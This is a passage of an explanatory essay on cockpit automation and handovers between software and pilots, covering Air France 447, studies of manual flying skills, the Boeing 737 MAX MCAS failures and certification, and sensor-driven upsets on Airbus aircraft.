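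Training has achieved less than one might hope. Airlines teach pilots to check the mode display after every selection, and the Flight Safety Foundation lists failing to do this among the errors that can lead to an approach accident. Checking helps only if the pilot knows what the mode will do. Mauro and colleagues argue that courses rely too heavily on set procedures. They would teach pilots what each mode controls, where it gets its information, what its target is and what happens when it reaches that target. Their results suggest that pilots do not learn this just by flying.

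Such teaching takes time. Woods and Sarter found that when training methods improved, companies tended to shorten the course and keep the same standard of proficiency. Training managers told them that manufacturers were building systems that airlines did not have enough time to teach. An airline that expects automation to cut its training costs is therefore likely to leave its pilots with the gaps that these studies found.

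## Air France 447: the autopilot switches off and the crew takes over

Pilots who only partly understand their automation may have to take over from it without notice. On 1 June 2009 the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 switched itself off at night over the Atlantic, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, and all 228 people aboard died. Engineers call the transfer of control between a machine and a person a handover.

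The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, did not have the flight recorders until search teams raised them from the ocean floor in May 2011. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) uses their data to reconstruct the flight almost second by second.

The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots so that they could take turns resting. At about 2:02 UTC the captain left the cockpit. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while his colleague on the left had 4,479. The captain had in effect made the less experienced man his deputy but never told the two of them together who was in charge.

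The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet through a region of tropical storms. The pilot flying was uneasy about the weather and wanted to climb, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. At about 2:08 the crew turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid storms on the radar, and slowed slightly.

### Ice in the speed sensors

Airliners measure airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face forward and catch the oncoming air. A computer compares the total pressure in the tube, *Pt*, with the static pressure of the surrounding air, *Ps*. Below the speed of sound, the Mach number is

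√(5[(*Pt*/*Ps*)^(2/7) − 1])

At Mach 0.8 the ratio of the pressures is about 1.52. If ice crystals partly block the tube and the ratio drops to 1.06, the computer calculates a speed of Mach 0.3, although the aircraft has not slowed down. In the BEA's example of an A330 at 35,000 feet, the displayed airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97. The displayed height also falls by about 300 feet, because the computer uses the Mach number to correct it. The probe's heater usually clears the ice within a minute or two.

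The A330 takes three separate measurements of its speed, and its flight computers, which follow hand-written rules, compare them. When the measured speeds suddenly dropped and no longer agreed, the computers rejected them. The autopilot disconnected at once, and the automatic thrust disconnected a few seconds later.

The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a set of rules with fewer safeguards. Normal law includes flight envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load whatever the pilot commands. A pilot who holds the stick fully back will not stall the aircraft under normal law, but can under alternate law.

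The angle at which a wing meets the air is called the angle of attack. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls, which means the air stops flowing smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The angle of attack is different from the angle of the nose above the horizon, so an aircraft that is falling fast with its nose 15 degrees up can have an angle of attack of 40 degrees.

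### Four minutes and 23 seconds

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls to the right. The pilot flying takes over, moving the stick left and back. |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:16 | His colleague says they have lost the speeds. The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. |
| About 2:10:30 | The colleague sees that they are climbing and asks him several times to descend. He lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
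| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 2:11:10 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, and begins to fall. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
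| 2:12:02 | Both co-pilots say they have no valid displays. |
| 2:13:32 | The pilot flying says they are about to reach 10,000 feet. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end, with the nose still 16 degrees up. |

Ice made the speed shown on the left display incorrect for 29 seconds and on the right display for at most 61 seconds. The engines and control surfaces worked normally to the end. According to the BEA's simulation, if the pilot flying had not moved his stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or height.

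The climb was dangerous because an aircraft at that height has little speed to spare. Mach 0.8 at 35,000 feet is a true airspeed of about 461 knots, or 237 metres per second. If thrust only balances drag, a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) has to be paid for in speed:

*v*² = 237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914, so *v* ≈ 196 m/s, or about 380 knots.

The real loss was greater, since the engines were at first giving less thrust than level flight required.

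The BEA finds the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand, since he was startled and may have seen the false loss of 300 feet on his display. Nobody knows why he kept pulling back. The BEA suggests he may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, which was harder than usual because alternate law had changed the aircraft's response in roll. He may also have been carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted before the autopilot disconnected. His colleague could not easily see what he was doing, because each A330 pilot has a separate small sidestick.

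### A warning that stopped and came back

The stall warning on an A330 sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading passes a threshold. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to be accurate, so Airbus designed the system to ignore their readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms, but without a valid reading the warning cannot sound.

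By 2:11:45 the aircraft was nose-up and falling so steeply that the air met it from far below. The forward-facing probes measured very little speed, so the angle-of-attack readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the angle had passed 40 degrees. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

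Anyone judging by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused a stall and raising it ended one, when the opposite is true. But this reversal began too late to explain why the aircraft stalled. By then the stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither co-pilot had mentioned it. The reversal probably did more to mislead the captain, who entered the cockpit just before the warning stopped and then heard it come and go. The BEA thinks recovery was doubtful by then, even for a crew that understood the situation.

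Its report offers several reasons why the co-pilots might have missed or dismissed the long warning:

- Another alarm, an altitude alert, had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.
- No display confirmed the warning, because the stall marker on the speed scale had disappeared along with the speeds.
- The earlier warnings had been so short that they could have seemed false. The ice had probably cut them off, since the threshold rises when the measured Mach number falls.
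- The pilot flying may have thought they were going too fast. He said he had the impression that they "have speed", reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the air brakes.
- He may have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which is true only in normal law.

A mode problem like those that Sarter and Woods described may have made things worse. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that shows a pilot where to steer, disappeared along with the speed readings and came back several times. Before the accident, the bars had guided the pilots to hold their altitude, but they returned in vertical speed mode, at one point with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them. The bars would have supported raising the nose, and only a few letters on the display showed that the mode had changed.

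### Other crews with the same failure

Faulty airspeed readings were a known problem, and the BEA examined 13 earlier cases in cruise on A330s and similar A340s. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and most stayed within about 1,000 feet of their cruising altitude unless the crew chose to descend.

None of those crews appears to have followed the official procedure, which was to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. They mostly held the aircraft steady or descended until the speeds returned. Many of the pilots who described such events also found the stall warning surprising or inconsistent. The Air France crew were similarly surprised and also missed the procedure, but unlike the others, they made a long climb and then failed to recognise the stall.

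In a case closer to that of Air France 447, an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM lost its airspeed readings at 36,000 feet in November 2003. Both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose 8 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. The pilots pushed the nose down hard each time, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. A startled crew can therefore make the same violent first movement and survive if they respond correctly to the warning.

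Because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far in these incidents, Air France, Airbus and the authorities regarded the danger as under control. They did not notice that crews had repeatedly skipped the procedure. Air France had decided to fit a different model of probe and modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

### Why a handover after a failure is hard

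Flight 447 bears out Bainbridge's warning that people tend to get a task back when it is hardest. The co-pilots had to fly by hand near the aircraft's maximum altitude, in turbulence and with unfamiliar controls, while working out what had failed. Pilots also have to keep flying after they take over, whereas drivers of automated cars can often brake to a stop.

The disconnection alarm alerted the crew to a problem, but no message on the central screen identified the cause. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. One gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the BEA counts the lack of a clear message about this among the factors behind the accident.

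A presentation from SA Technologies, the company of the engineer Mica Endsley, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. The crew of Flight 447 detected the failure within seconds but never understood the state of the system. They had been busy discussing the weather and had just changed course, but the autopilot had been making all the small corrections, so neither man had a recent feel for how the aircraft handled at that altitude.

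In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how this state affects people. Volunteers made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The researchers varied how much of the decision-making the system did, then made it fail. After the failure, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. People who had kept more control lost less of their awareness. Under full automation, people still noticed the basic facts but understood their meaning less well.

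Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is the shift from actively working something out to passively receiving the answer. This would explain why telling people to watch more carefully does not solve the problem. However, the participants made their decisions at a desk and were not frightened, so the experiment shows the effect of having been out of the loop but not the effect of startle.

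Startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden event, can disrupt movement and thought. The BEA considers it normal that the autopilot disconnection surprised the crew and thinks startle helps explain the force of the first control inputs. Startle also contributed to a breakdown in teamwork. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do, and his colleague soon became preoccupied with calling the captain back. At 2:11:37 the colleague took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately. Neither clearly announced what he was doing.

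### Which flying skills fade

The two co-pilots also had no training in flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their few stall exercises had been at low altitude, and they had expected the warning.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined which skills airline pilots keep. The researchers put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator for about five hours. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away, while the researchers gradually took away the automation. An experimenter's assistant acted as co-pilot and carried out orders but gave no advice.

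Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, though they were rusty. During the busy missed approach, they strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking tasks. Without the flight management computer and its map, they had to follow their position from radio beacons, remember what came next and reset the equipment. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Only one of the 16 pilots finished without a significant error. Seven misidentified the point where they had to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards and three went below the minimum safe height. All but one could tune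 the radio beacon, so they had not simply forgotten how to use the equipment.

The researchers also recreated a failure like the one on Flight 447. They blocked the simulated pitot-static system so that every airspeed display was wrong, and switched off the messages that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, and 15 diagnosed it. Even so, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column before a stall. Eight set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

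Fourteen of the pilots lowered the nose when the shaker first went off, unlike the pilot flying on Flight 447. The warning itself may partly explain the difference, since a shaking column is harder to overlook than a voice among other alarms. The 747 pilots also knew they were in a test.

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the full automation on, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more set off the stick shaker more often during the airspeed failure, with a strong correlation of 0.76.

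Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their minds wander get less practice at following the flight, and so lose the skill. The correlation is consistent with this but cannot prove it, because less able pilots might also be less attentive. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers. It does show that pilots with long experience and good handling skills may still be unable to diagnose a failure.

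### Better routine flying, worse failures

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014), combines the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and workload tended to fall. But when the machine failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well.

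The harm was most likely once automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For a pilot, this is the step from a display that shows the aircraft's speed and height to a flight director that shows where to steer. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that, in a simulated control task, people benefited most in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made it harder for them to recover when the computer failed.

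Whether a trade-off like this is worth making depends on how often failures happen. Let *p* be the share of flights on which the automation fails, *b* the average reduction in harm on all other flights, and *c* the extra harm on a flight when it fails. More automation then reduces total harm if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*

If the automation fails on one flight in 100,000, the extra harm from a failure must be about 100,000 times the benefit of automation on a routine flight to cancel out that benefit. A crash can be that much worse than a slightly less safe routine flight, so weighing the two requires real figures.

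Defenders of cockpit automation can point to the fall in passenger deaths. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Cockpit automation spread over the same decades, but so did more reliable engines, ground proximity alarms and better crew training, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Still, a roughly 39-fold improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation has made airline flying more dangerous overall.

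I think the defenders are right about the total, and that Flight 447 does not justify removing autopilots. It is a good reason to test crews in the conditions in which they will have to act before counting on them as a reliable backup. A clear message about what has failed, for instance, can also reduce the problems seen in these experiments.

### Training since the accident

The BEA asked European regulators to require pilots to practice regularly flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators in Europe and the United States to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack, which the crew of Flight 447 did not have.

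In 2013 the FAA ordered US airlines to teach pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from full stalls and other upsets, in which a plane unintentionally reaches an extreme angle or speed. It gave them until March 2019 to comply. European regulators introduced similar upset training. Also in 2013, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allowed, because continuous use of automation could weaken their skills.

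The problem remained in December 2014, when the crew of an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 mishandled a fault that was not critical in itself. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people aboard.

Practising for instrument failures does not always help pilots handle them. All three pilots of Flight 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but they did not make the connection. In the exercise the speeds disagreed without the flood of messages that the co-pilots faced over the Atlantic. In the 747 study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn about those but little about failures in general.

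Making training less predictable is a more promising approach. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) gave one group of airline pilots varied simulator exercises in an unpredictable order and another group a predictable set. In a later test with a surprise failure, the first group was better at applying what it had learned. The test came soon after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

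Hand-flying policies address only part of the problem. Hand-flying exercises the hand and eye skills that pilots retain best, and a pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps following the flight director gets little practice in working out where the aircraft should go. Casner and colleagues recommend some flying without either, and more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis.

Accident figures are a slow way to find out whether the new training works. At the 2021–2025 accident rate, airlines worldwide have about seven fatal accidents a year from all causes, in nearly 40 million flights. Stalls account for only some of these, so even if the training halved the number of fatal stall accidents, the change could take many years to distinguish from chance. Airlines would find out sooner by testing pilots with unannounced failures in simulators, particularly if they repeated the tests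 months after the course.

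## The Boeing 737 MAX: software that overruled its pilots

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on bad data and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. The computers on Flight 447 had instead rejected bad data and left the flying to the crew. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people aboard: Lion Air Flight 610 near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

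Boeing called the software the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. In both crashes, it followed the rules that engineers had written by hand. The dispute was over control authority, the power to determine what an aircraft does when the pilot and the software give it different commands.

### What MCAS was for and how it worked

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more economical Airbus A320 and decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so engineers had to mount the engines higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a steep, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column slacken when its resistance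 should have changed smoothly. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, found them inadequate and turned to software.

Two parts of an airliner's tail control its pitch. The pilot's column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back. In front of them is the stabiliser, a much larger surface. An electric motor tilts it to "trim" the aircraft, so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the column. Pilots run the motor with thumb switches on the column, and they can also turn a hand wheel that moves the stabiliser through cables.

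MCAS worked through the stabiliser. It activated when three conditions held together:

- the autopilot was off,
- the flaps were fully up, and
- the angle of attack, as measured by one sensor, was above a threshold that varied with the Mach number.

MCAS then pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. The full movement took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse it with their thumb switches, but if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore set MCAS off again after each correction by the pilot. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight.

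Pulling back on the column of a 737 normally cuts off the motor when an automatic system is trimming the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the cut-off whenever MCAS was active. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out that a pilot who does not know which system is moving the stabiliser cannot predict whether pulling will help. They classify this as a mode error, of the kind Sarter and Woods had studied decades earlier.

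### Lion Air 610

The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics fitted the aircraft with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high because a repair company had miscalibrated it. On that evening's flight the captain's stick shaker started at take-off and never stopped, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. After this had happened several times, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim motor with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew completed the flight by trimming with the hand wheel.

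The pilots on the aircraft's previous flight did not record in its log that the stick shaker had activated or that they had used the runaway stabiliser checklist. Mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked the two most useful clues. World of Aviation's *Indonesia releases final report on Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crash* (2019) lists this omission among the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators identified.

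Flight 610 took off the next morning with the same sensor. As the nose lifted, the stick shaker started, warning of a stall, and the captain's speed and height displays disagreed with the first officer's. The captain called for the actions for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond and later had trouble finding the checklist.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up and had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. The crew then retracted the flaps a second time, with no discussion in the published transcript. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and each time the captain brought it back up with his thumb switch.

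He never mentioned this. Barshi and colleagues think he may not have been fully aware of it, with the column shaking in his hands throughout. When he asked the first officer to take over, the aircraft was in trim and flying normally. The first officer did not trim back far enough, the nose-down movements accumulated, and the aircraft dived into the sea. As on Flight 447, a pilot took control without knowing what his colleague had or had not been doing to keep the aircraft safe.

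### What Boeing had told pilots

Neither Lion Air crew could have looked up MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, its employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system.

On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a much more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. Boeing says it told the FAA and airlines about MCAS many times and described it as new. That seems to be true, but most of the pilots who flew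 the aircraft still did not know MCAS existed.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. The revised manual had to describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instruct pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, leaving the trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The order did not mention MCAS, but Boeing did in a message to airlines three days later. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

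### Ethiopian 302

On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right sensor's, and the captain's stick shaker started. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain corrected only part of the movement. Five seconds later MCAS acted again. He cancelled all of the second movement, but part of the first remained.

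The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them, as the FAA's order required. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but it also disabled the pilots' thumb switches. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The engines stayed near take-off power and the aircraft gained speed. The faster a 737 flies and the further it is out of trim, the harder the hand wheel is to turn. The first officer tried it and said it was not working.

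The flight recorder shows two very short nose-up movements of the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, so somebody had probably turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft did not recover.

Ethiopian investigators concluded that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure and training, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's own actions, including their failure to reduce power. A crew that reduced power and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches might well have survived. The FAA's order mentioned only in a note that pilots could trim first. These pilots would have had to follow the right sequence within a couple of minutes, close to the ground, with a false stall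 warning shaking the control column.

### How aviation classifies failures

Before approving an airliner, regulators expect its manufacturer to list what could fail, judge how bad each failure would be and show that the worst ones are sufficiently rare. The limits for large aircraft are roughly as follows:

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
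| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Noticeably less control or more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The billion comes from a simple calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. If an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures, keeping to that record allows each of them a probability of

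10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Separately, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A failure's severity class therefore affects the system's design as well as the probability calculations. If a sensor fault could cause a catastrophe, the system needs more than one sensor.

### How MCAS got its rating

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser to its limit for no reason. It rated this failure "major" in normal flight because it expected pilots to notice the trim wheel turning, hold the nose with the column or thumb switches, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. With that rating, the design did not need a second sensor.

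Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous" in the rare conditions outside normal flight, such as a very steep turn. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how Boeing met the stricter limit for this rating. Boeing assumed that an aircraft spends one-thousandth of its time in such conditions and multiplied this fraction by the system's failure rate. One failure in 10,000 hours would then be enough, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. The panel said the one-thousandth figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation. Both accident aircraft were in normal flight, where Boeing had rated the failure only "major".

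MCAS also became more powerful after the early analysis. The original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed, when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high. In 2016 test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. A stall in level flight involves no unusual g-force, so the new version could not require high g-force as a check on the angle-of-attack sensor.

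Boeing's pilots reassessed the change in a simulator and did not change the rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some documents for the FAA still described the older, weaker system. Information about MCAS was spread across several documents and groups, and the FAA had by then delegated most of its certification work on the aircraft to Boeing. The panel thought that if the FAA's engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have noticed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

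### The four-second assumption

The ratings depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem in one second and respond within another three. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves 1.08 degrees in four seconds, a movement that a pilot can easily overcome.

The figures came from FAA guidance for test flights, which requires pilots to wait three seconds after noticing a fault before correcting it. Manufacturers seem to have treated this instruction as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. The panel found no studies to support that prediction, and traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. Research by Casner and colleagues had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the failure.

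On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew managed to recognise and stop MCAS, but this took them three minutes and 40 seconds, according to ThePrint, 55 times the assumed figure. Investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after only two uncorrected MCAS activations.

Boeing's tests did not reveal the problem because engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false angle of attack. The pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but they did not have to deal with the stick shaker or the conflicting speed and height readings on the two pilots' displays, which a faulty sensor also causes. A test pilot looking for one fault will find it much faster than an airline crew who think they may be about to stall.

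Accounts differ on how far the tests went. Boeing told the NTSB that its pilots had assessed MCAS moving to its limit. According to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019), the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assessed only three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees, and no repeated activations.

Several people at Boeing had come close to the problem:

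- In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether to raise the rating, since not all pilots would react quickly enough. Six internal documents later mentioned the result, but Boeing never passed it to the FAA. The test involved a steep turn, so it was not a rehearsal of either crash.
- In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS.
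- In 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim. A colleague replied that this was not a safety issue, although a pilot might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

At a meeting in June 2016, engineers considered a falsely high sensor reading and decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, other systems such as the stick shaker would also react, and MCAS was "small in comparison". The engineers treated the stick shaker's reaction as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but in practice it helped to stop the pilots from recognising what MCAS was doing.

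The reasoning was also circular. MCAS got a low hazard rating because Boeing assumed pilots would respond quickly if it failed. The low rating allowed Boeing to use one sensor and fitted its view that pilots did not need to know about the system. Using one sensor and not telling pilots about MCAS both made a quick response less likely.

### Airbus flight envelope protection

Airbus had given software authority over pilots long before, and much more openly. On the A320 and later models, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Under normal law, these computers protect the flight envelope by limiting the angle of attack, keeping the bank angle within 67 degrees and the nose between about 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down, and preventing loads that could damage the structure. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick fully back and get close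 to the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without judging where the stall begins.

It also helped in the landing on the Hudson River. The captain of Flight 1549 pulled the stick fully back just before his A320 touched the water. The software kept the plane from stalling, but it also held the nose slightly lower than he commanded.

Boeing has traditionally preferred protections that a pilot can overcome by pulling harder on the controls. MCAS departed from that tradition, and the pilots did not know it was on the aircraft.

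Like MCAS, the Airbus software depends on its sensors. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330, Flight 72, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false readings, including angles of attack of about 50 degrees. The flight computers compared the readings from the three units. When a reading spiked, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted it as real.

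This happened twice within three minutes. The first time, the computers pitched the nose down sharply to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It dropped more than 600 feet and threw people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of these people seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia. Australian investigators never found out what triggered the fault in the unit.

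Unlike MCAS, the software on Flight 72 compared data from three sources. Each of its false commands lasted less than two seconds before the captain regained control, whereas MCAS kept adding to its earlier movements. Airbus later changed the rule the software used.

Comparing sensors also fails if several of them go wrong in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles during a climb from Bilbao. The computers relied on the two that agreed and put the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew held it level by pulling back on the sidestick, and eventually switched off some of the air data to stop the computers from pushing the nose down.

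### What changed before the MAX returned

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again on 18 November 2020, and European regulators followed in January 2021. The new version of MCAS resembles one that Boeing had already built for a US Air Force tanker, the KC-46:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX, 2017–2019 | 737 MAX since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
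| Activations | One at a time, with no repeats | Repeated while the reading stays high | One for each time the angle becomes too high |
| Strength | Limited | Can overpower the column | The pilot can always overcome it with the column |

MCAS does not operate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, according to an FAA official's testimony to Congress, reported by Air101 (2019). Boeing also repaired the sensor-disagreement alert, which had not worked on the Lion Air aircraft. The manuals now describe MCAS, and pilots must train in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had tried hard to avoid. European regulators let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker.

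### One bad design or a general hazard

There is strong evidence that MCAS was simply badly engineered. Boeing had a safer version on the tanker, and its own staff raised the right questions about the MAX. The Independent reported that Indonesian investigators concluded MCAS should have had a redundant, fail-safe design. If MCAS had used a second sensor and had not activated repeatedly, neither aircraft would have crashed as it did.

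But Boeing made the same assumptions about how pilots would respond for flight controls on all its models, and those assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to have manufacturers re-examine every other type of US airliner that relied on them. Flight 72 is also evidence that the hazard is wider, since Airbus had been much more careful and its software still acted on false data.

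Good engineering evidently makes the hazard much smaller but does not remove it. Flight 72 was the only known upset of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. If it counts as "hazardous", that rate is within the limit of one per 10 million hours, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. The MAX, by contrast, had two catastrophic accidents in its first 22 months of service.

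Taking authority away from software is also risky. Flight 447 stalled after its protections had switched off, and with reliable data they would probably have prevented the stall. When sensors disagree, designers can have the software keep acting, possibly on false readings, or have it stop and leave the crew without its help. The new MCAS stops, which is a reasonable choice because pilots can fly the MAX without it. In every case here except Lion Air 610, the crew found some way to disconnect the software or outlast it, though only briefly on Flight 302. Proposals to let software block a hostile pilot would have to remove the crew's ability to do this, and an aircraft with nobody aboard has no crew to do it.

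## The flydubai attack and automatic landing: taking control away from a pilot

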